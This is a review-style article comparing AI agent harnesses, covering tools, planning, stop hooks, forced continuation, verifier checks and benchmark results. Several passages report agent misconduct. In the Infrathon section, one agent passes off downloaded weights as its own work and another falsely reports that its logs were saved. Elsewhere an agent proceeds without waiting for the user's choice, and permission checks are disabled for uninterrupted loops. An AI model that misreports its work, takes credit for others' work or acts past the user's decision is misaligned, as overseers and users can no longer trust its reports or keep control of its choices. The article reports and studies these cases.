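Most of Malena's advantage over Best-of-N came from choosing better among its submissions. If each run's best submission had always been chosen, both would have reached the 71st percentile. When they chose by their own validation scores, Malena lost 1.9 points and Best-of-N lost 6.8. This is probably because a single session measures all its attempts on the same held-out data, whereas independent sessions each choose their own, so their scores aren't comparable. In a 12-hour test, a shared starting point cut the loss from 5.4 points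 to 2.0, but it also made the best submissions worse, and the final result did not improve.

The records of Malena's runs suggest that the model does much of the searching itself. In one run on a whale-identification competition, the code had settled into a two-stage design by the 17th of 80 snapshots. Later changes improved individual pieces, such as the image model and the threshold for declaring a whale new.

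### What Malena still contains

Malena is more than a bare loop. Whenever the model ends its turn before the 24 hours are up, the harness reports the remaining time and prompts it to continue. This is forced continuation without an evaluator. Malena also has tools for registering submissions, checking hardware use and remaining time, and running jobs in the background. OpenCode adds compaction, a to-do list and subagents, and a watchdog kills commands that are about to exhaust memory.

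Without the background-job tools, Malena won medals in 62.1% of competitions, which is not clearly different from the standard version. Removing the hardware-and-time tool as well lowered the rate to 50.6%, 8.9 points below standard Malena (interval 1.7 to 15.9). That is about the same as the rate for the search procedures, whose sessions also lacked these tools. Malena's lead over them may therefore come as much from access to a clock as from the model's freedom to organize its own search. The clock seems to matter mainly in long sessions, since adding both sets of tools to a six-hour session raised the medal rate only from 36.8% to 37.9%.

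The medal rate fell by 10.6 points (interval 3.7 to 17.9) when the harness sent messages about elapsed time at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the budget. Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that the unexpected messages distracted the model. Similar information had helped when the model could look it up. In a 12-hour test on harder tasks, messages about idle hardware lowered the average percentile by 7.8 points, and a library of eight written engineering strategies had no clear effect.

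Brilliantov and colleagues removed tools but kept the prompt to continue, so their results don't show how Malena would perform if the model could end the run. Other experiments directly test the prompt to continue.

They also reduced the context window from one million tokens to 64,000 on ten tasks, with four runs of each. The harness then compacted the conversation an average of 9.5 times per run and discarded about three quarters of it each time. The share of runs that won a medal fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, a difference of three runs in 40. The medal-winning runs with the smaller window had gone through an average of 3.25 compactions before their first medal. Runs can therefore succeed despite repeated compaction, but the intervals (42–72% and 35–65%) are too wide to tell whether it makes a medal less likely.

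### Adding more agents

The top rungs of the ladder added agents to Malena. Brilliantov and colleagues tested these rungs on 14 tasks of medium difficulty, excluding tasks that Gemma 4 31B could solve and tasks that Kimi K3 could not.

| Version | Medal rate (95% interval) | Medal rate with the best submission chosen | Difference from one session, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.7% (48.2 to 62.9) | 60.4% | – |
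| With background subagents encouraged | 45.2% (38.1 to 54.8) | 47.0% | −10.5 (−22.0 to 1.0) |
| Three parallel sessions | 52.4% (42.8 to 61.9) | 60.7% | −3.3 (−14.9 to 8.2) |
| Three parallel sessions that exchange messages | 33.3% (23.8 to 40.5) | 53.0% | −22.4 (−33.7 to −10.8) |

Only the version with messages was clearly worse. Much of its loss again came from choosing badly among submissions, since its best submissions would have won medals in 53.0% of cases. The evidence against subagents is weaker than the 10-point drop suggests. In a 12-hour test, encouraging subagents raised the medal rate from 40.3% to 44.3%, and that difference was not significant either. The standard version also let the model start subagents, so the test measures only the effect of encouraging delegation and letting it run in the background. The parallel sessions also shared one graphics processor, which may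 have slowed them.

### Malena and the specialised harnesses

Brilliantov and colleagues then ran four published harnesses for machine-learning engineering on 30 competitions. With GLM 5.2, Malena had a medal rate of 62.5% (58.3 to 66.7), and the next best harness, AiScientist, had 47.1% (42.3 to 52.2). The margin depended on the model. With Kimi K3, Malena tied with another harness, Arbor, at 60.0%. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor had 50.0% and Malena 44.4%, but the difference was not significant.

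The clear exception was the smaller model Gemma 4 31B, with which the tree-search harness MLEvolve beat Malena by 10.5 percentile points (interval 6.4 to 14.7). MLEvolve also led in medals, 22.2% to 17.8%, but this difference was not significant. A search procedure may therefore help a weak model even if it is redundant for a strong one.

In a second benchmark, NatureBench, agents try to beat the best published results from papers in Nature journals. With GLM 5.2, Malena succeeded on 21.7% of 40 tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, the figures were 26.7%, 27.1% and 11.7%. The intervals for Malena and AiScientist overlap heavily with both models. On NatureBench, the agents could check their scores as often as they liked, and only the best score counted. This may have put MLEvolve at a disadvantage, because it checked about half as often.

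Malena's simplicity increased its token costs. A run with GLM 5.2 cost an estimated $12.12 in model calls, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist. The two produced similar amounts of text, but Malena kept resending one growing conversation, whereas AiScientist split its work into shorter ones. Renting the graphics processor for 24 hours costs another $24 to $85, so the total is about $36–97 for Malena and $26–87 for AiScientist. The sixfold difference in model costs would matter much more on tasks that need no expensive hardware.

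Because Malena is their own system, Brilliantov and colleagues also checked whether they had configured the competing systems badly. On ten tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, MLEvolve's medal rate was zero at maximum reasoning effort and 25% at medium effort, because shorter reasoning let it make more than three times as many attempts in the same time. They used medium effort in the comparison, but the size of the effect shows how easily a poor configuration could be mistaken for a poor harness.

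### How much of the work to plan in advance

Malena lets the model choose the steps. In *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the harness specifies them, in theory and in experiments.

In their model, a harness divides a task into stages. Each stage asks for a certain amount of progress and allows the agent *M* attempts to make it. The mismatch *ρ* measures how far the requested amount lies from anything the agent can reliably deliver: it is the square of the distance beyond a tolerance, divided by twice the variance of the agent's progress. The chance that a single attempt bridges the gap is then at most about e^(−*ρ*), and *M* attempts multiply this by at most *M*. Each stage also has a fixed cost *η* for the handover. Over all stages *t*, this gives

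P(success) ≤ exp(−Σ [*η*ₜ + max(0, *ρ*ₜ − ln *M*ₜ)])

A stage that is too large or too small raises the mismatch *ρ*, and every extra stage adds another *η*. The benefit of retries grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, *M*, so offsetting a mismatch of 5 takes about 150 attempts. In a simulation where an agent had to reach a total of 100 in random increments, allowing more attempts per stage soon stopped helping, and the remaining failures came from increments that did not fit the stage.

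To test this on real tasks, Wang and colleagues had one model write workflows of one to ten steps for 32 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line problems, and had GLM-5 carry them out. The pass rate rose until the workflows had six steps and then declined. This fits the theory, but GLM-5 tried each task only once at each length. With 32 attempts per length and a pass rate near 50%, the 95% interval is about 17 points either way, so the peak could easily be at a different number of steps. The test also had no condition without a workflow, so it can't show whether six steps are better than none.

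Instructions on how to work within a stage can help or hurt. They change the log-odds that the agent stays on course from *ω* to *ω* + *Γ*, where *Γ* is positive if the instructions favor courses of action that can still succeed. An agent with an even chance of staying on course improves to 73% if *Γ* is 1 and drops to 27% if *Γ* is −1. This is essentially Bayes' rule, and a designer can't use it to tell beforehand whether *Γ* will be positive or negative.

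In an experiment on chart analysis, the effect of adding instructions depended on the kind of instruction. Wang and colleagues had a model describe charts from partial data without seeing the images. As they added general demands on the analysis, the share of answers with unsupported claims rose from 20% to nearly 90%. When they instead added rules to respect the limits of the data, the share stayed near 35%. Each percentage is based on only about 18 answers, but a rise of about 70 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance.

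Wang and colleagues conclude that a harness should specify the opening stages of a workflow and stop once another stage would add more risk than it removes. That point comes sooner for stronger agents. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent given only the first three steps finished, while an agent given the full workflow kept revising intermediate decisions and never finished. This single case only illustrates the rule.

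### Plans, tools and context in coding agents

A supplied plan might also help just by making the prompt longer. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, controlled for this on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. They gave some agents a plan for the task and others the same number of words from the shop's policy in shuffled order. The real plans raised success by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The more usual 95% interval would reach roughly zero. Most of the gain came on the more complex tasks. The plans were written by hand, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the writer knew about the solutions, so some of the gain may come from hints that an ordinary planner would not have.

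Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested a planning tool in which the model writes its own plan and the harness repeats the current version in every prompt. They also replaced the file and search tools with only a shell, and varied how the harness handles a full context window. The table gives success rates and costs per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs.

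| Model | Planning tool and full tool set | Without the planning tool | With the shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |

The planning tool nearly doubled the success rate of the smallest model, which ended 69% of its runs with no file edits when it lacked the tool. For the two strongest models, the tool did not significantly change success rates but cut costs by about 30%, mainly because the models spent fewer turns rechecking their edits.

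The 550B model did best with shell-only access, which also cost less than half as much. Mistral did far worse with shell-only access on these bugs. On Terminal-Bench, its success rate rose from 37.1% to 43.8%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Model strength alone therefore does not determine which tools an agent needs. The shell-only version also lacked automatic syntax checks after edits, which may explain some of the difference.

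Context management mattered most when the context window was small. With 32,000 tokens, the versions that shortened the history beat the unmanaged version by an average of 35.7 points on SWE-bench. With 128,000 tokens, the advantage shrank to 2.7 points. The unmanaged version stopped when the window overflowed, which happened in 79% of runs at the smaller size and 9% at the larger. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing these early stops. The cheapest approach on average was to delete old tool output first and summarize only if necessary. A tool for retrieving the deleted output did not improve results, and in more than half of the settings no model used it.

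### Evaluators, gates and checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues also tested two kinds of checking. One, an evaluator that could send work back for repair, doubled the cost without a measured improvement in success. Agents succeeded in 36.2% of runs with it and 37.9% without it.

A check at the end of the run had a larger effect. A second call to the same model read the last few messages and accepted or rejected the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%), and it cost less than a cent per run. The share of runs that ended with an accepted wrong result fell from 57% to 21%. The check does not improve the agent's work, and it comes too late to prevent a refund that the agent should not have made.

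Zhang and colleagues value such a check by adding the value of extra successes to the losses avoided by rejecting wrong results, then subtracting the added cost. But they count a correct result as a success even if the check rejects it, which leaves out the harm of withholding good work. The check stopped 83 wrong results and withheld 16 correct ones. If we count that harm and ignore the check's small cost, the check is worth using if accepting a wrong result does more than about a fifth as much harm as withholding a correct one. On a smaller set of airline tasks, it also rejected 61% of wrong results, but it rejected 7 of 17 correct ones, so the tradeoff was less favorable there.

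Other ablations show that the value of a check depends on what can go wrong. *Veritas* (2026) describes a harness in which an agent writes the checks for a task. When the harness no longer supplied unstated domain rules, its agreement score fell from 0.787 to 0.472 on customer-service dialogues but did not change on software bugs. In *VeriHarness* (2026), one agent resolves disputed claims and another challenges agreed ones. Making the two agents share one context lowered scores on all five benchmarks, as did removing their skill library.

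*Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) reports that 16 tasks that had not ended in a fatal mistake did so when the agent's actions were no longer checked before it took them. In 12 of these tasks, the checks would have blocked the fatal step. Removing the agent's memory of what it had already seen raised the number of tasks with needless repeated observations from 14 to 48.

Task success rates can miss the effect of a permission gate. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), removing a layer that approves code before it runs left task completion at 80% but lowered policy compliance from 95% to 90%. The effect is small, though. Every rate in that test is a multiple of five, as it would be if there were 20 tasks, and the drop in compliance would then amount to one task.

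Work on checkpoints has focused on when restoring one can help. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) argues that it helps only if a different state of the files or the environment would remove the obstacle. It does not help an agent that has overlooked evidence it already has. A plain restore also erases what the agent learned about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the conversation and the environment but keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts. This addresses a weakness of the simple checkpoint formula, which assumes that every retry has the same chance of success.

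### How small an effect these experiments can detect

Because the 24-hour runs were expensive, Brilliantov and colleagues did only three or four per task. They calculated their intervals by resampling those runs while keeping the tasks fixed, so the intervals indicate how results might vary if the agents repeated the same competitions, but provide little information about performance on new competitions. Resampling from so few runs also makes the intervals roughly 13–18% too narrow.

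Fan and colleagues ran each task once per setting and compared settings with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that the model solved in one setting but not the other. Even if all of those tasks favor the same setting, at least six are needed to reach the 5% significance level. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so no difference below six tasks, or 6.7 points, can be significant there. The 550B model solved 45 of them with the shell alone and 40 with the full tool set, and that difference of five tasks is too small to be significant.

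Removing a part from a harness built around it can also do more harm than adding that part to a minimal loop would do good. When *Veritas* lost the component that turns evidence into verdicts, its agreement score fell to 0.250, well below the 0.563 that OpenCode scored without a special harness. Brilliantov and colleagues avoided this problem by adding parts to a small loop, but that approach can miss parts that help only in combination.

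An experimenter needs about 1,570 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five percentage points around a 50% success rate. Comparing versions task by task reduces that number, but for 24-hour runs it is still far more than was feasible in these studies. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a permission gate prevents a disaster in one run out of a thousand, an experimenter needs about 3,000 runs without the gate to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

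## Experiments on when the agent may stop

A rule for ending a run can stop the agent before the work is finished, or let it continue when the work is already finished or hopeless. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) checks an agent's trajectory for both errors. The agent stopped too early if its last output does not meet the task's requirements, and too late if it kept reasoning or calling tools after giving its final answer. Guarding against one error makes the other more likely. For example, *AgentStop* (2026) describes a system that saves energy by ending runs that look likely to fail, but warns that some of them would have succeeded.

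The minimal loop lets the model decide whether to continue or stop. It runs until a reply contains no tool call. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examines 17 widely used agent frameworks and finds this rule in OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer toolkits, among others. Anthropic's toolkit also has a cap on turns, which limits runs that go on too long but doesn't prevent runs from ending too early.

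### Ways to keep an agent working

The simplest way to prevent an early stop is to send a fixed message. The UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* documents the standard agent in Inspect, the institute's framework for testing models. If a reply contains no tool call, Inspect sends a message telling the model to proceed "using your best judgement", or to call the `submit` tool if it has finished. Malena's prompt to continue is similar but includes the remaining time.

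The submit tool is a mechanism of its own, because the run normally ends only when the model calls it. In the minimal loop, the message and the tool together would replace lines 8 and 9:

```
if reply.tool_calls is empty:
    history.append("Continue, or call submit() if you are done.")
    continue

if reply.calls("submit"):
    attempts = attempts + 1
    if attempts == max_attempts or score(reply.answer) == 1.0:
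        return reply.answer
    history.append("Incorrect. Try again.")
    continue
```

`max_attempts` defaults to 1, so the first submission ends the run. Like mini-SWE-agent's completion phrase, the tool guards against accidental endings, but a model can still submit work that it mistakenly treats as finished.

A stop hook is code that the harness runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn, and it can block the agent from stopping. In Claude Code, a stop hook can run a script, such as a test suite, or prompt a model. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a shortcut for hooks that prompt a model. The user types `/goal` followed by a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass". After each turn, a small, fast model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent has met the condition.

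```
if reply.tool_calls is empty:
    verdict = small_model(goal, history)
    if verdict.status in ["met", "impossible"]:
        return verdict
    if no_tool_calls_for_several_turns(history):
        return "stopped, goal still set"
    history.append(verdict.reason)
    continue
```

The "impossible" verdict and the check for idle turns can end the run when the agent cannot meet the condition, but both may fail if the agent keeps calling tools without making progress. Anthropic suggests adding a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. The small model also judges this limit from the conversation, so it is less strict than a counter in the code.

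The "Ralph Wiggum" method, named after a character in *The Simpsons*, puts the loop outside the agent. Geoff Huntley published it in July 2025, and Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, recounts how it went viral at the end of that year. Its core is one line of shell script:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | agent; done
```

Whenever the agent exits, the script starts it again on the same prompt. Each restart clears the context, so the new session has to work out from the files what earlier sessions did. In December 2025 Anthropic released a Claude Code plugin based on the method. According to Tessl, a software company, the plugin uses a stop hook to return the agent to the same instruction until it meets a stated condition or the user stops it. Dex objects that the plugin misses the point of the method, which was to "carve off small bits of work into independent context windows", not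 to run forever.

### PaperBench's two agents

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) includes an early experiment on forced continuation. Agents had up to 12 hours per paper to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. Their work was graded against a detailed list of requirements, and the score is the weighted share of requirements met.

The basic agent ran until the model chose to end or time ran out. All models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often ended early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they could not solve. Starace and colleagues then built an "iterative" agent that could not end early and tested three models with it. The table gives average scores in percent, with standard errors.

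| Model | Basic agent, could end early | Iterative agent, could not |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 8.5 ± 0.8 |
| o1 | 13.2 ± 0.3 | 24.4 ± 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 ± 0.8 | 16.1 ± 0.1 |

The iterative agent also had new prompts telling the model to work piece by piece, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the longer runs. Claude seldom ended early, so it had less to gain from being prevented from doing so, and the new prompts may have suited it badly. Starace and colleagues suspected this too, and thought Claude might beat o1's 24.4% if they stopped the basic agent from ending early but kept its original prompts.

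### Do newer models still stop too early?

Agents often stop before their time runs out, though some do so much more than others. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed recorded runs from two benchmarks that score work as the agent submits it. AutoLab's research-engineering tasks have time limits of 2 to 12 hours, and FrontierSWE's software tasks have a limit of 20 hours. In AutoLab, agents ended 66% of 665 runs themselves, at a median of 32% of the allowed time. In FrontierSWE, which includes newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6, 77% of runs ended before the limit. On AutoLab, GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its runs itself and typically used 21% of the time, whereas GLM-5.2 ended 38% and typically used all of it.

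In about 11% of stops on AutoLab, the agent had not decided to stop. In 5.0% of stops it announced a next step but attached no tool call, in 4.3% it wrote the call as ordinary text, and in 1.6% it waited for approval from an absent user. Inspect's fixed message would restart the agent in all of these cases. In another 87% of stops, the agent claimed to have completed the task, but these claims were a poor guide to whether it could have done better. The same model did better in another run of the same task for 24% of the runs that claimed to have reached an optimum or a limit, and for 46% of those that made other claims of completion.

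To estimate how much the stopped agents could have gained by continuing, Zheng and colleagues looked at runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score when the agent stopped but were still in progress. By the deadline, these runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. These gains may overstate the benefit of forcing agents to continue, because an agent that keeps working by choice may have more ideas left than one that has stopped.

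*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao et al., 2026) used a stop hook on six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents had 12 or 24 hours to speed up or otherwise improve software for training and running AI models. In 135 of 150 runs, the best score rose during the second half of the run. The median gain was about 3%, and 33 runs gained more than 10%. Three runs improved by 7%, 14% and 25% after the agent had declared the work complete. But Hu and colleagues selected those three as examples and ran no agents without the hook, so its average effect is unknown.

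A larger token budget does not help an agent that leaves most of its budget unused. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents five million tokens to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts. Some agents ran out of tokens and did substantially better without the limit. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often marked the task complete early, and one agent delivered a partial file of 49 answers after using about 1% of its tokens.

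Models that quit early still benefit from more working time, as they did on PaperBench. When Zheng and colleagues calculated the effect of starting a new run after each early exit on AutoLab, GPT-5.5 gained 13.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also quits early, gained 7.3, compared with an average of 4.4 across all seven models. It is harder to tell whether forced continuation still harms some models, as it may have harmed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because AutoLab, FrontierSWE and Infrathon all count an agent's best submission, so nothing it does afterwards can lower its score.

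### Continue, restart or give up

Zheng and colleagues calculated these gains by replaying the records. If a run ended at 30% of the time limit, they added another recorded run of the same model on the same task, cut it off at the limit, and kept the better score. Over all models, this raised scores by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. The gain came from extra work, which averaged 26% of the time limit on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE. A harness that only divides the same working time among several shorter runs does about as well on AutoLab but 9.6 points worse on FrontierSWE.

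Restarting agents whose scores had stopped rising made results worse in these records. When the replay also restarted runs that had gone 20% of the time limit without improvement, scores fell by 4.6 points on AutoLab and 11.5 on FrontierSWE. A long stall makes an improvement in the next step less likely, but it does not make the eventual improvement smaller. The size of that improvement depends on what Zheng and colleagues call headroom, the distance between a run's best score and the level that other runs reach on the same task. For example, of two GLM-5.2 runs that had stalled for about 10% of the time limit, the one with 65 points went on to gain 22.7, and the one with 91 gained 1.0.

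Their model of the decision is short. Let *π*(*x*) be the chance of an improvement in the next step after a stall of length *x*, *μ*(*g*) the expected size of that improvement with headroom *g*, and *c* the cost of a step. Another step is worth taking if

*π*(*x*) · *μ*(*g*) > *c*

A rule based on this idea, which also restarted agents that quit, beat the best simple rules by 5.9 and 5.4 points when runs used half the time limit on average. The rule estimates headroom from other models' scores on the same task, which are available for a benchmark but usually not to an ordinary user. The result is also weak evidence about stuck detectors, because they look for repeated actions rather than flat scores.

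The replay could not test a prompt to continue, because neither benchmark had recorded one. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence on a related choice, comparing one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long on six tasks. The best short run reached 103% of the long run's score on single operations and 97% on components, but only 77% on whole systems. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) also reports that continuous work beats independent restarts. These results don't count against a Ralph loop, because it keeps the files between runs, while each new run in these comparisons started from scratch.

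Starting a fresh session may help when an agent has concluded that it should stop. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which agents optimizing code for graphics processors kept declaring their results optimal and waiting, even after they were prompted to continue and restarted. The harness resumed each agent's old session after a restart, so the agent's earlier conclusion was presumably still in its context. This is only one run, but it fits Dex's argument for independent context windows.

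Preventing an agent from stopping also gives it no information about what work remains. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find between 10 and 100 distinct items in software projects, while a checker outside the model confirmed each one. They tested three harnesses across three models and two agent implementations. The standard harness succeeded in 43 of 216 runs. A harness that blocked every attempt to stop before the count was complete succeeded in 55. The third also kept a list of submitted items, removed duplicates and moved repeated searches on to new pages, and it succeeded in 157. On a second set of tasks, made up of small edits and checks, neither the standard harness nor the blocking one completed any, while one that tracked the remaining work completed 25–50%, depending on the model.

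The newest model in these comparisons was GPT-5.4. The tracking harness reminded the agent and also corrected some of its actions. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, products with their own harnesses, solved many tasks with 50 items but only three of nine with 100, and adding a checklist to the prompt did not help.

### What forced continuation costs

The most obvious drawback of longer runs is that they use more tokens. When Starace and colleagues tripled o1's time limit to 36 hours, its score rose only from 24.4% to 26.0%, and they estimated that a single 12-hour run cost about $400. Stopping early can even be efficient. On AutoLab, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest gains relative to the time they were given, but the highest relative to the time they worked.

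Further work can also spoil a good result. In the replay, when the harness kept the last attempt instead of the best, restarting agents that quit scored 7.7 points lower than a single run on AutoLab and 8.6 points lower on FrontierSWE. A harness that forces agents to continue therefore needs checkpoints and a way to tell which version is best, but often no such measure exists. Huntley calls it "overbaking" when a Ralph loop runs too long and starts to add things like post-quantum cryptography. Dex ran a loop for six hours to tidy up a web interface's code. The team liked the result but never merged it, because it soon conflicted with their other changes. Dex's company now runs such loops for one pass a night.

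If an agent can stop only by claiming success, a false claim becomes more useful to it. Claude Code's goal checker can accept such a claim because it sees only the conversation and cannot run commands or open files. Anthropic advises users to state in the goal condition how the agent should prove the result, for example by showing that the test command exits without an error. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement in which the agent submits a certificate and an ordinary program checks it against a record of the evidence. This works only if someone can specify in advance what evidence the task requires.

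Infrathon shows why the check should not rely on the agent's own report. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was asked to reduce the memory that a video-generation model uses while running. It downloaded the weights of a human-designed program for compressing that memory and submitted them as its own work. In another run, DeepSeek's solution reported that its logs were saved before it had finished writing them to disk. A separate reviewer model rejected both submissions. Every run had the stop hook, so we can't tell whether the pressure to continue contributed to either failure.

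Finally, an agent sometimes stops because it should ask a person something. Cai and colleagues count a question to the user as premature stopping if the agent has not yet found enough items, and their harness blocks it. Blocking questions makes sense in a benchmark without users, but in ordinary work it can take a decision away from the user. A bug report titled *Agent proceeds with option B without waiting for explicit user choice* describes an agent that offered three options and asked which the user preferred. The harness sent an automatic message that the task appeared incomplete, and the agent went ahead with one of them.

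Permission gates prevent only some of these mistakes. Claude Code's goal feature leaves them in place, so in manual mode the agent still has to ask before it runs a command that the user's settings do not allow. But choosing between two designs may not require such a command. Users who want uninterrupted runs also have a reason to turn the gates off, and Dex found that the Ralph plugin failed in cryptic ways unless permission checks were disabled. A separate tool for asking questions, which pauses the run until the user answers, would let a harness distinguish an agent that needs a decision from one that has stopped too early.

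## Experiments that run the same models in several harnesses

People who set up an agent usually choose a complete harness, including its tools, time limits and stopping rules. Comparing complete harnesses can test whether a good result carries over to another model or kind of task, although it can't attribute a difference to one part of the harness, as an ablation can. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark in *Finding the Right Fit*.

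Li and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses. OpenHands includes the stuck detector described earlier, Pi is the minimal agent with four tools, and DeepSeek Harness comes with 26 tools. The fourth, openJiuwen, is a framework for building agents, which they used to make a coding agent with seven tools. This agent prompts the model to re-check every requirement before finishing, and to continue if it stops without marking the task complete. Li and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code.

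The three benchmarks were TUA-Bench (120 general tasks in a command-line terminal, each with a 40-minute limit), ALE-CLI (99 professional tasks, most with a two-hour limit) and Terminal-Bench 4 (63 hard command-line tasks with an eight-hour limit). Each configuration had one counted run per task, for a total of 6,204 runs.

### How model rankings change with the harness

The table gives the percentage of Terminal-Bench 4 tasks solved.

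| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Codex or Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | – |

Claude leads GPT by 7.9 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30.2 points in Pi. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval for this 38-point shift is about 14 to 62 points. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole shift, but 38 points is probably an overestimate, because OpenHands and Pi are the two harnesses in which the gap between these models differs most. Claude's lead in OpenHands is much less certain, at five tasks with an interval from −9 to 25 points. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a separate study, also reports that changing the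 harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

The best harness for a model also depended on the task. GPT did best in openJiuwen on TUA-Bench and in Pi on the other two benchmarks, and GLM-5.3 had a different best harness on each. Only Kimi K3 had the same best harness on all three, scoring highest in openJiuwen by 5.6 to 11.1 points. Compared with the next best harness on each benchmark, openJiuwen did better on 55 tasks, worse on 27 and equally well on 200, so a few unusual tasks don't explain its lead. On ALE-CLI, however, openJiuwen led Pi by 24.8 points on life-science tasks but trailed it by 2.3 points on computing and mathematics.

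On TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4, openJiuwen also sent the model a message before each call giving the time remaining. The Malena study suggests that this information can matter a lot. However, it cannot explain Kimi's lead on ALE-CLI, where Li and colleagues did not add the message.

A vendor's harness looks like a reasonable default for its own model, but a developer with a particular workload may find a better one. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, but OpenHands beat it by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex never gave GPT its highest score and trailed the best alternative by 2.2 to 4.8 points. Coming first is a strict test, because the vendor's harness has to beat all four alternatives. If all five were equally good, it would come first only about once in five comparisons, and here it did so in two of six. Codex and Claude Code beat the average of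 the four alternatives in five of the six comparisons.

DeepSeek Harness is also a vendor's product. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ranked last of the four harnesses on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI but first on Terminal-Bench 4, where it solved six tasks and openJiuwen solved five.

### How much the harness matters compared with the model

Studies disagree about whether the model or the harness has the larger effect, and the scores from Li and colleagues can support either answer. The next table averages each model's scores over the four general harnesses and each harness's scores over the five models.

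| Benchmark | Lowest and highest model average | Lowest and highest harness average |
|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 57.1 and 64.3 | 57.9 and 64.3 |
| ALE-CLI | 46.0 and 54.5 | 44.3 and 52.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 6.7 and 54.0 | 27.9 and 34.6 |

On the first two benchmarks, the range is about as wide for harnesses as for models. On Terminal-Bench 4, the range for models is seven times the range for harnesses, largely because Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved so few tasks. Without those two models, the ranges there would be 14.7 points for models and 8.5 for harnesses. The harness can therefore look unimportant because a study included some weak models, or important because it included a weak harness.

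The choice of models also affects a widely cited result from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks built with industry experts and the source of ALE-CLI. Huang and Sun (2026) report in *Does the Harness Matter?* that scores varied by 18 points across models in one fixed harness, OpenClaw, but by only 5 to 6 points across harnesses with a fixed model. The published table gives slightly different figures. Fourteen models in OpenClaw completed between 4.3% and 21.1% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 19.1% to 24.0% across five harnesses and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.2% to 20.4% across three.

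Huang and Sun also built ALE-Claw, a smaller version of OpenClaw, to find out how much of the harness a strong model needs. It keeps the main loop, the tools and compaction, but leaves out long-term memory and user preferences. With GPT-5.5, ALE-Claw completed 23.0% of tasks, OpenClaw 21.1% and Codex 24.0%. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5.5 did not need the removed features for single tasks, though users who work with an assistant for weeks may still want them.

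The result does not hold for every model in the table. With the older GPT-5.4, ALE-Claw completed 11.8% of tasks, OpenClaw 20.5%, and Codex 7.2%. This 13.3-point range is more than twice what Huang and Sun report for the models they compared. Including GPT-5.4 would have made their conclusion about small harnesses less reassuring.

On coding benchmarks, estimates of the harness's effect range from almost none to about as large as the model's. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. *How good is your harness?* finds that picking the best harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 gains about as much as picking the best model.

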